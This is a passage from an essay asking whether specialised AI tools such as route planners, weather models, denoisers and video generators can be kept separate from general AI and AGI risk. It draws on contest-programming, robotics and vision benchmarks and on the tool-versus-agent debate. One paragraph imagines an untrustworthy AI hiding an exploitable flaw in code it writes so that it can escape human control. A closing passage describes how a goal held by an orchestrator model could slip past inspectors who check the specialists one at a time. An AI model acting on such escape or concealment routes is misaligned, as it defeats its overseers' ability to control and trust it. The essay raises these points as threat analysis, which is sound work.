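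In chess, programs designed to capture human understanding of the game did worse than the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The examples in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" support the claim that hand-built expertise loses to scale. People often take the essay to claim that specialised systems also lose to general ones, but the examples don't support this. The machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and the winning speech recognisers only transcribed speech, so in each case one narrow system beat another. In the essay, "general" describes a method that works on many problems, such as search or learning, rather than the range of jobs the finished program can do. MuZero's training method is general in this sense, although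 each trained version is narrow.

Stockfish went through the same change and remained just as narrow. For years it judged positions using rules its programmers had written. They added a small neural network in 2020 and had removed the hand-written rules by 2024. Google similarly replaced linear regression with a neural network for predicting travel times. Both changes followed the bitter lesson, and both produced better specialised systems.

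### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares hand-built expertise with learning. OpenAI's general model o1 had a rating of 1673 on CodeForces, a contest site that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players. The company then prepared a version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Extra training on programming raised the rating to 1807, and a human-designed contest strategy raised it further to 2214.

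For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. The system ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts. In the live contest o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so this selection strategy added 57 points.

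OpenAI's next model, o3, had more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and no elaborate strategy designed by its developers. It reached a rating of 2724 on CodeForces and scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 programs, out of about 1,000, on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its answers with those of the fast one.

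This is good evidence for Sutton's view of hand-built expertise, although the strategy was not the only difference, since o3 was also a newer model with much more training. It is weak evidence that general systems beat narrow ones, because o1-ioi was itself a general language model with some extra training. Hand-designed strategies can still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar method of grouping and ranking brought a freely available general model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

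*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker Nvidia, gives a closer comparison of specialists with generalists. The researchers turned two general models into contest specialists. The smaller one, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions written by another general model, and then by trial and error. The table gives scores on the 2025 Olympiad with a single attempt at each problem.

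| Model | Type | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Nvidia model, before specializing | General | 130 |
| Small Nvidia model, after specializing | Specialist | 291 |
| Large Nvidia model (550 billion parameters), before specializing | General | 273 |
| Large Nvidia model, best specialized version | Specialist | 356 |
| GLM-5.2, from another developer | General | 396 |

Specializing a small model took few resources and improved it enough to outperform a general one with 18 times as many parameters. But neither specialist matched GLM-5.2, even though the best version was trained on GLM-5.2's solutions.

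The large specialist scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems under the contest's time limits, using repeated attempts and up to 760 graphics processors. The best human scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues had made several adjustments for that contest, but they may not have helped, since the standard procedure later averaged 521.7, with runs between 495 and 545.8. The third premise looks weak for programming, because these specialists began as general models and learned from the output of other general models.

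### Robots

General models have recently made surprising gains in robotics, where purpose-built systems used to lead. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's control of a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks that require memory, such as tracking a cube after a container has covered it. At each step, the model received camera images and chose where the arm should go next. Without any training on these tasks, it succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes. The best specialist system on the public leaderboard had a success rate of 60.8%.

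Astra chose positions and a conventional motion planner moved the arm there, while the specialist controlled the joints directly. The specialist was also trained on only 1,587 demonstrations. When its developers gave it about nine times as many, its success rate rose to 75.5%, so a shortage of data explains part of the gap. The specialist did better than Astra at pressing a button at the right moment to stop a moving cube, succeeding 82.7% of the time compared with 54%.

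Controlling a whole body is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up in 43. Astra succeeded in every test episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. The test compared language models only with one another, so it shows what general models can now do but not whether they outperform specialised systems.

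*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the company Playground, ranks general and specialised systems together using results from many robot benchmarks. Language models take the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models to control robots, because one such model, Astra, is rated 382 points higher than its programming ability would predict. Those extra points multiply its odds of outscoring a given rival by about nine. If the suspicion is right, some of the language models' success comes from specialised training inside a general model.

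These general models are still very slow, which matters more in a real kitchen than in a simulator that can pause until the model responds. Jedlicki and colleagues report an average of 9.5 calls to the model per episode at 18.3 seconds each, or nearly three minutes of waiting. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second run of simulated movement took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours in total. On real robots, Playground reports that the best language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and that each one it completes takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

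Physical precision is another weakness of general models. *VICTR* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. The robot put a square on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. The researchers concluded that robot-specific models are still better at physical execution.

Combining general and specialised systems may work best for now. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra matched or beat the best published results on most of 12 benchmarks when it could study the same demonstrations as the specialised systems. Astra did substantially better when it reviewed movements proposed by a specialised controller before the robot acted, though the constant reviewing was expensive.

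### Weather, proteins and chess

Weather forecasting is the clearest case in which specialised systems still outperform general ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches specialised AI weather models at numerical prediction. Language models help with related tasks, such as interpreting warnings and deciding who should receive them.

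GraphCast, one of Google DeepMind's weather models, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. It predicts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at many heights, at six-hour intervals, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. Each interval has roughly 80 numbers at each of a million points, so a ten-day forecast contains more than 3 billion. GraphCast can produce that forecast in about a minute on a single specialized chip.

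A language model would be poorly suited to this forecast even if it could predict the weather perfectly, because writing out the numbers would be expensive. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges $40 per million tokens written by GPT-6.2 Astra. At one token per number, the forecast would cost more than $120,000 to write out.

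The sensible approach is to let the language model use weather tools. *Zephyrus* (2025) found that models with access to data and tools answered far more weather questions correctly than models working from text alone. One version of the system, using GPT-5.2, identified locations with 90.4% accuracy. But every model failed at global forecasts three months ahead, and none was good at writing weather reports. Newer models would probably do better, but a language model that gets its forecast from GraphCast still depends on a specialised system.

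For proteins, the argument for specialised systems rests more on reasoning than on measurement. AlphaFold succeeded because its developers designed the network and chose the data for one scientific problem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) predict that a system that has to both model protein structures and fold laundry will not match a specialised system at either task. They report no test of a 2026 general model against AlphaFold.

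Chess, like weather forecasting, requires a program to repeat a simple calculation an enormous number of times. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and costs almost nothing to run. A language model that takes half a minute over each move would need extraordinarily good chess judgement to make up for examining far fewer positions.

### What it would cost to ask a general model about traffic

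Nobody seems to have directly compared a language model with Google's travel-time network, but a rough calculation shows how much more computation the language model would need. The network's inputs for one stretch of road include about 340 recent speeds, and writing all the inputs as text would take at least 1,000 tokens. The language model's reply, with a little reasoning and predictions for all five horizons, might take another 100.

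GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so each reply would cost 1.2 cents, with 0.8 cents for reading and 0.4 cents for writing. Google's system covers about a million stretches of road, and updating each one every two minutes would take 720 million replies and cost about $8.6 million a day. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, charges a quarter as much, so it would cost about $2.2 million a day, or $800 million a year. It also would not have learned from millions of trips on those particular roads.

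A capable general model would probably write a prediction program, which is another specialised system, rather than work this way. General AI is therefore more likely to replace the engineers who improve route planners than the route planners. This would make improvements faster and cheaper, but the third premise requires only that engineers can manage without general AI, as Google's have.

### The engineering case for specialization

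Specialised systems have advantages besides cost. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, however complicated it is inside. Software engineers have long divided large programs into modules of this kind. With a precise specification of what a module must do, they can test it separately and sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct. They can also limit its access to what it needs. An image denoiser, for example, needs images and a processor but not internet access, so an attacker who took it over could do little harm.

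General models are harder to secure than specialised ones. They learn from enormous amounts of web text and images, which makes private or malicious material difficult to spot. They also accept long and varied inputs, which gives attackers more ways to bypass their restrictions.

The argument from verification applies only partly to routing and rendering systems. Programmers can prove that Dijkstra's method finds the fastest route for given travel times, and that the denoiser's weighted averages stay within the brightness range of the original pixels. But nobody can prove that a neural network's predicted travel times are right, because they depend on what drivers will do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learned systems fit poorly with formal specification, and that people may never agree on a specification for tasks such as content moderation. For travel times, engineers have to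 compare predictions with actual trips instead, which is still much easier than testing a model that people can ask to do anything.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also present the best statistical argument against their own position, which is known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures *k* unrelated quantities, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if *k* is at least 3, multiplying all the measurements by the following factor gives a smaller total squared error on average:

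factor = 1 − (*k* − 2) / (sum of the squared measurements)

If the three measurements are 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 9 and the factor is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The estimates become 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. This works because random errors tend to make the squares too large, and shrinking the measurements corrects for that. Learning about several things together can therefore work better than learning about each separately, even when they are unrelated.

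El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. A simpler objection is that the guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. A company that only needs good travel-time estimates has no reason to accept worse ones from a system that is better at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Sutton that methods that scale with computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model as computing power grows, but they think the model will still benefit from working only on proteins. One reason is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the tasks compete for the same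 parameters. Many large models now process each input with only some of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as specialization inside a general system.

They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is less persuasive, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those in worlds where yesterday's rush hour is no help in predicting today's. Real problems share much of their structure, and a general model can exploit it.

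Their argument from limited resources is stronger. With the same budget, a system built for one task should beat one built for thousands. But in practice the budgets are very different. A robotics laboratory with 1,587 demonstrations is competing with a company that could spend billions of dollars on a general model because it can spread the cost over a huge number of customers.

Supporters of separation should also be careful about citing this paper as support. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They expect it to consist of many specialized parts. But a system that could learn hacking and persuasion as quickly as protein folding would raise most of the concerns about AGI, whatever its internal design.

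### Which specialists are likely to last

The comparisons suggest that a specialised system is likely to keep performing as well as a general one if it has plenty of data, its inputs and outputs always take the same form, and there is a clear score to train on. Plenty of data lets it learn the task without drawing on knowledge from other areas. A fixed format means it never has to interpret an unfamiliar request, and a clear score lets its developers keep improving it automatically. A need for very fast or very frequent answers also favours specialised systems, because large models would cost too much.

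| Task | Data | Inputs and outputs | Score | Likely leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Decades of global records | Fixed | The weather that follows | Specialist |
| Chess | Unlimited, from games against itself | Fixed | Win, draw or loss | Specialist |
| Contest programming | Tens of thousands of problems | A new problem in words each time | Hidden tests | General model, or a specialist derived from one |
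| Household robotics | Scarce | Varied | Clear in a simulator, harder to check in a home | General model, if time and cost don't matter |
| Travel times | Huge numbers of trips | Fixed | Actual travel time | Specialist |
| Denoising | Studios can make more | Fixed | Difference from a clean frame | Specialist |

Contest programming shows that a clear score isn't enough for a specialised system to match a general one. Hidden tests grade every program automatically, but each problem is new and written in ordinary language, so broad training helps.

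Routing meets every condition. A general model could at best match Dijkstra's method at finding the fastest route. There is more room to improve the travel time predictions, mainly on unusual days. A language model could read that a stadium concert ends at ten or that train drivers are going on strike, which traffic speeds don't reflect until the roads fill. The forecasting survey describes similar systems for online shopping, in which language models summarize promotions and holidays to help predict demand. For traffic, a language model could read the news a few times an hour and pass warnings to the specialised model at very little cost. The models of 2026 can already do this, so better traffic prediction is not a reason to build more powerful ones.

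Denoising also meets the conditions. A studio can render as many pairs of noisy and clean frames as it needs and score each output against the clean frame, although a viewer may notice a flaw that a pixel-by-pixel comparison misses. A general image model that repaints the frame might produce a more attractive picture, but a director who has approved the lighting and the actor's face wants only the noise removed.

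The greater threat to the denoiser is that studios might stop rendering. If video generators become controllable enough for film work, there will be fewer grainy frames to clean, even if the denoiser is still the best tool for cleaning them. But the replacement would be a system that makes video, so even a complete change in how studios make films would not show that they need AGI.

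## Whether narrow tools stay narrow

A specialised system can be the best one for its job and still become hard to separate from general AI. Companies put general models into narrow products, and some models built for one purpose turn out to have many other uses. Narrow and general AI also run on the same chips, and users often prefer a system that acts for them to one that only gives advice. The third premise, that engineers can build and improve narrow systems without general ones, depends on how hard these connections would be to undo.

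### Gemini in Google Maps

In March 2026 Google Maps gained Ask Maps, a feature that uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to answer questions in ordinary language. Daniel (2026), in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, gives the example of someone who wants to charge a dying phone without a long wait for coffee. A route planner can't answer this request. Ask Maps has to infer that cafés often let customers charge their phones, then find one that isn't busy. It can draw on information about more than 300 million places.

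By August, Ask Maps could also order food. In an example from *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026), a user asks for a spicy noodle dish to collect on the way home. Ask Maps finds open restaurants along the route and, once the user has chosen one, puts the dish in the shopping cart. The user then checks and completes the order. People can also let Ask Maps read their Gmail so it can account for flights and hotel bookings, but this setting is off by default.

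Google Maps as a whole is therefore no longer narrow, but its routing probably still is. Daniel credits Gemini with the answers and with part of a new three-dimensional view of the road, which it helps build by analysing street-level and aerial photographs. Daniel doesn't mention Gemini when describing the traffic system, which takes in more than 5 million updates a second. This omission is stronger evidence than omissions from company announcements usually are, because Daniel runs Maps and was advertising what Gemini had done for it, and so had good reason to credit Gemini with better routes if it had produced them. Google's experiment in ten US cities also improved traffic without a general model.

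If Google removed Gemini from Maps, drivers would lose the conversational features and some of the scenery shown on the map, but they would probably get the same routes and arrival times. Ask Maps depends on the routing system more than the reverse, because Gemini needs traffic forecasts to answer questions about a journey.

General models may still improve the map that the routing system uses. For instance, Maps can read a shop's new opening hours from a user's photograph of its sign. The same approach could find a new one-way street, which would change people's routes. But reading signs is a well-defined task with plenty of examples to learn from, so a specialised system could do it too. Google's decision to combine the two kinds of AI in one app therefore barely weakens the third premise.

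### Video generators with other abilities

Film studios want video generators to produce footage, but a generator can't make convincing footage without learning something about how the world works. To show a ball rolling off a table, it has to predict that the ball will fall. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators*, published in February 2024 when the company introduced its Sora generator, describes larger video models as a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world".

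Sora could often keep track of a person who passed behind something, and it could show a man leaving bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora generated the game's world and controlled the player at the same time. OpenAI had not programmed in any rules about objects or three-dimensional space. The company acknowledged that Sora got the physics of breaking glass wrong and sometimes showed people eating without any change to the food. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called the ability to understand and simulate the real world an important milestone for achieving AGI.

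Google DeepMind later tested its Veo 3 video generator on tasks it was not designed for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model a picture and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video starting from that picture. For a maze, the picture showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, and the instruction was to slide the red circle along the path to the green one. A program then checked whether the circle had crossed any walls.

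The team tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 attempts at each, and measured performance on seven. The table shows four of the seven, with Veo 3's best result from ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the edges of objects in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised system |
| Cover each object in a different flat colour | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image generator, Nano Banana |
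| Line up all the animals in a picture so that a program can count them | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solve a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Counting the best of ten attempts makes Veo 3 look more reliable than it is. If it had only a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each attempt, it would still solve about 79% of mazes within ten. The colouring test used only easy pictures with one to three large objects, and a specialised system did better. Veo 3 scored 0.74 when the instruction specified a green background but 0.66 when it specified a white one, possibly because its training videos contained many green screens.

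A language model also rewrites users' instructions before Veo 3 receives them, so it may have solved some of the puzzles itself. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect it did for Sudoku. It probably didn't solve the mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. Veo 3 could not show how to fold laundry or plan how to get a sofa through a small door, and it did worse than chance at visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape.

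Even so, the improvement over Veo 2 was large for models released a few months apart. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models, once cheap and reliable enough, to replace most specialised vision systems, as language models replaced separate programs for translating and summarising text.

### What later tests found

Results from 2026 support part of this forecast. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave a more advanced version of Nano Banana a small amount of additional training on vision tasks (*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*). The model outputs its answers as images. For example, when told to colour every skateboard yellow, it produces an image in which a program can locate the skateboards by their yellow pixels.

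This model narrowly beat the best specialised system at judging distances, by 0.929 to 0.918. On a test of labelling street scenes, it scored 69.9, while SAM 3, a specialised system, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on the test's own data, but a specialised system that had trained on it scored 84.2. Specialised systems also do best in robotics and weather forecasting when they have plenty of data for the exact job.

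Reasoning has proved harder for video models than recognizing objects. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot or finding a way through a maze. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video follows the rules, so a video that finishes a task but breaks one of two rules once gets 1 × (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that videos that look logical often fail closer checks, which it calls an "Illusion of Reasoning".

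He and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way generators remove noise. If the early steps send the circle down a dead end, the later steps tend to sharpen that image rather than correct the path. Language models can detect a mistake partway through an answer and change approach, an important advantage on long problems.

Some of the failures come from how researchers present the task. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict which of three buckets a ball would land in after rolling down ramps. Veo 3.1 was right 41.3% of the time when given a simple sketch, but 59.3% when an image editor had turned the sketch into a realistic picture of a billiard ball and wooden shelves. Taking the most common answer from 20 videos raised this to 68%. At the team's price of $3.20 a video, each 20-video prediction costs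 $64, while an ordinary physics program could calculate the answer for almost nothing.

Training can also make a video model good at a particular kind of reasoning. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a video model trained on mazes solved 72.2% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This training gave the video model an advantage, but the result suggests that some visual problems are easier to solve in pictures than in words.

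### From film footage to training grounds

Veo 3 can take on a great many jobs without redesign or retraining, so by that test it is not narrow, even though it is limited to what it can show in a short video. Aguirre's three properties are more reassuring, because a video generator is fairly general but has little autonomy and uneven intelligence. It can't send messages, run programs or pursue a goal after the clip ends.

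The greater concern is what developers can build with it. Google's Genie models generate worlds that people or AI agents can move around in. In *Project Genie*, Google contrasts its earlier agents for chess and Go with AGI, which has to cope with the variety of the real world, and says it developed Genie 3 to support its work on AGI. According to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), the latest version runs in real time with sound, and Gemini models help steer it. Google called such worlds "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because developers can train and test agents in them. The columnist who quotes this in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* doubts that a convincing imitation of the world amounts to understanding it. But pilots learn from simulators that understand nothing, and agents can too, so the objection doesn't show that Google is wrong about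 the training.

OpenAI has made a similar choice, ending an entertainment product but continuing the more general research. In March 2026 it announced the closure of the Sora app, which used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Sora's research team stayed on to work on simulating the world for robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

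Google has combined video generation with a general-purpose model in Gemini Omni, which it announced in May 2026 (eWeek, *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, 2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes how the model makes and edits video using Gemini's reasoning and its knowledge of science and history. A user can ask for an accurate clay animation of how proteins fold, which requires some knowledge of biology as well as of what clay looks like.

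A general video model can also improve a narrow product. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to generate practice scenes for its driverless cars, including the readings that the cars' laser sensors would give. Most companies train driving simulators only on their own road recordings, which contain very few tornadoes or elephants. Waymo can simulate both because Genie had learned from a huge variety of other videos. General AI has a real advantage in preparing the cars for rare events, but the narrow system already worked. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles by themselves when the company announced the simulator.

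Video generators are a partial exception to the third premise. Making them better at showing how people and objects behave also seems to make them more general and more useful for training agents. A denoiser doesn't have this problem, because removing grain from a frame doesn't require predicting what the people in it will do next. Someone who wants the benefits of computer-generated imagery while avoiding general AI can support better renderers and denoisers without reservation, but has to decide how capable video generators should become.

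### Chips and code

The hardware behind today's general models originally came from video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to calculate new positions for a very large number of points, many times a second. In two dimensions, the calculation for each point is:

new *x* = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

new *y* = *c* × *x* + *d* × *y*

With *a* = 0, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, these formulas rotate an object by a quarter turn, so a corner at (3, 1) moves to (−1, 3). The calculation for each point doesn't depend on the others, so chip makers designed graphics processors to do thousands of these calculations at once.

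A layer of a neural network does the same kind of arithmetic. Here *x* and *y* are the layer's inputs, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are weights that the network learns. A real layer may have thousands of inputs and millions of weights, but the work is still mostly multiplying and adding, which graphics processors do very quickly.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a network to recognize objects in photographs. Training took less than a week. Their entry in that year's ImageNet contest had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. Wiedemer and colleagues credit this result with starting the deep learning revolution.

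People who bought graphics cards for games, and studios that bought them for visual effects, therefore unintentionally helped pay for the hardware of general AI. This shows that a harmless application can speed up a dangerous one, but it is no longer a strong reason to worry about games or films. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $115 billion from data centres and $11 billion from gaming. AI companies now pay for the chips they need, and would continue to do so even if game sales stopped.

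Running on the same kinds of chips also doesn't make narrow AI dependent on general AI. A studio can use a graphics processor to render a film whether or not another company uses the same type of chip to train an AGI. The overlap mainly makes enforcement harder, since a warehouse full of chips could be used for either purpose.

Software connects narrow tools to general AI more closely. General models now write much of the code in ordinary products, which can include route planners and renderers. The finished program is still narrow, because a route search written by a language model can do no more than the same search written by a person. Engineers can also work without coding models, as they used to, and they could keep using today's models if governments stopped only the development of more powerful ones.

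However, a narrow program can be unsafe if an untrustworthy AI system wrote it. A system trying to escape human control could hide a weakness in the code of a harmless-looking product and use it later. Programmers would have to find the flaw among thousands of lines they hadn't written. The same problem could affect Bengio and colleagues' plan to train specialist models on data from a general model. In both cases the danger comes from the general system, so it is a reason to be careful about which models write important software, not an objection to narrow tools.

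### Why people let tools act

Ask Maps fills the shopping cart but doesn't pay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that limits like this tend not to last. "Want" is figurative. The essay claims that agents are worth more to their users and can also become more intelligent, so companies that sell agents will beat companies that sell tools.

The economic half of the argument starts from the time people take, which matters more as the program gets faster. Suppose a trading program needs one second to find a deal and a person needs one second to approve it. Removing the person cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1, which makes trading twice as fast. If engineers then make the program ten times faster, a trade takes 1.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 without, so removing the person makes trading eleven times as fast.

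The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first the human players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly lost because they interfered with a good program, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

These examples don't apply equally to every tool. A driver who takes 5 seconds to approve a route for a 20-minute journey would save less than half a percent of the time by skipping that step. Driving takes up most of the time, and Branwen points out that people really want to arrive without having to drive, not to get good directions. This explains why companies have spent so much on driverless cars, which are still narrow tools, and so little on route planners that don't show the route.

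A system that orders dinner for any user at any restaurant, by contrast, has to understand requests in ordinary language, read menus and operate other companies' software. People who want help with miscellaneous errands will therefore tend to want a general agent. Demand for delegation does the most to undermine the separation of narrow tools from AGI risk in cases like this.

The other half of the argument is that acting helps a system learn. A route planner that is unsure about a new road could send a few drivers along it and measure how long they take, while a passive planner would have to wait for someone to try it. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

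Branwen's argument is persuasive about performance but less so about danger. Many of his examples are choices within a computation, such as which parts of an image to examine closely or which examples to train on. A program can make such choices without being able to send an email. Google's alternate-day experiment took account of how its advice affects traffic, which is the kind of improvement Branwen has in mind, but the system could still only recommend roads.

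*Tools want to become agents*, an essay on a discussion forum, describes a subtler way for a tool to go from giving advice to acting. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is the most capable resource its owner has. A shopkeeper who asked how to keep the shelves full might be told to let the program place the orders. That might be good advice, and each owner who followed it would turn a tool into an agent.

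### How far rules and liability can help

Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although "the pressure will always be there". Aviation shows that regulation can withstand such pressure for a long time. Autopilots have flown airliners for most of each journey for decades, but regulators still require pilots in the cockpit, even though some airlines would like to save on salaries.

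Liability makes companies pay for their products' mistakes. Suppose pressing a button to confirm a food order takes ten seconds, which the average customer values at 5 cents. A wrong order costs the company $30, and the button prevents every wrong order. If an agent without the button gets one order in 500 wrong, its mistakes cost an average of 6 cents an order, so the company should keep the button. If the agent improves to one mistake in 1,000, the cost falls to 3 cents, and the company should remove the button.

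Liability therefore keeps a product at the tool stage only while the agent is unreliable. This is sensible for food orders, because nobody needs a confirmation button that costs more than it saves. But liability is a poor safeguard against AGI risk, because an agent could be reliable in everyday use and still cause a catastrophe in unusual circumstances, and no company could pay for the damage afterwards. A fixed rule, such as the requirement for pilots, doesn't weaken automatically as the technology improves, although companies will have a growing incentive to lobby against it.

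Some people doubt that even fixed rules would hold. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but predicts that researchers would build agents anyway because they enjoy making things. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it. These are good reasons to expect agents if there are no rules. They are weaker evidence about what would happen under rules with serious penalties, since many things that researchers would enjoy making and customers would buy are illegal and rare.

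### Drexler's services

If people want help with everything, a collection of narrow systems might provide it. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this idea in 2019 in *Reframing Superintelligence* and called it Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a defined job with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops.

"Comprehensive" services include developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service collects examples, another proposes designs for a network, a third trains the network, and a fourth looks for errors. The hospital's staff decide whether to use the result. Together, the services have learned a new task, as people expect an AGI to do, but no single system has done so.

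Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research. He thought AI could speed up its own development because researchers could automate the steps of their work one at a time. This would not require a program that rewrites itself and becomes more capable each time, which is what many people who worry about AGI imagine. For long-term plans, some services could suggest options, others could criticize them, and people would choose.

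He did not claim that this would make agents harmless or impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important. The proposal shows that society could get very broad abilities without a single AGI, but it does not show that everyone would choose that route.

### Societies of specialists

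*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific design, which would replace giant general models with many small language models, each better than any person in one field. Each specialist would train on problems generated from an organized body of knowledge, such as a database of how diseases, genes and drugs are related. Another small model, called an orchestrator, would divide up each request and send the parts to the right specialists. To evaluate a new drug, for example, it might consult specialists in biochemistry and law, which would then reconcile their findings.

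Belova and colleagues mainly want to reduce energy use and improve reasoning, rather than lower the risk of losing control of AI. In their proposal, a request would activate only the specialist models it needed, and these could be small enough to run on a phone. They argue that a growing collection of such models could "asymptotically approach the breadth of AGI", which would make a single all-purpose model unnecessary.

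The weak point is coordination between the specialists. If a request requires ten handoffs and each preserves the necessary information 98% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 82% of cases. A problem may also fall between two fields and be detected by neither specialist. A single model that covers both fields avoids some of these failures, which may be one reason the leading products of 2026 are single models. The orchestrator also has to interpret requests on any subject, and Belova and colleagues describe it as general-purpose. Their design therefore reduces the system's use of general AI but doesn't eliminate it.

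A collection of this kind could be as general as an AGI if it had enough specialists and a good way to create more. Whether it would be as dangerous depends on which specialists it includes and what the orchestrator can do. A collection that covers medicine, law and engineering would be much safer than a general agent if it forgot each request after answering it and left every action to a person. Its operators could leave out hacking, whereas removing one skill from a single large model is difficult. They could also read the messages between specialists if these were in plain language.

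Belova and colleagues compare the same modular design to Lego, because organizations could swap specialists in and out without retraining the rest. Somebody could add specialists in hacking, persuasion and AI research, then give the orchestrator a lasting goal, a memory and a bank account. The result could do whatever an AGI with the same skills could do, and people would have the same reasons to fear losing control of it. An inspector who examined the specialists one at a time might miss this, because the goal and the plan would be in the orchestrator, which could be one of the smallest models in the system.

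## What would be given up without AGI

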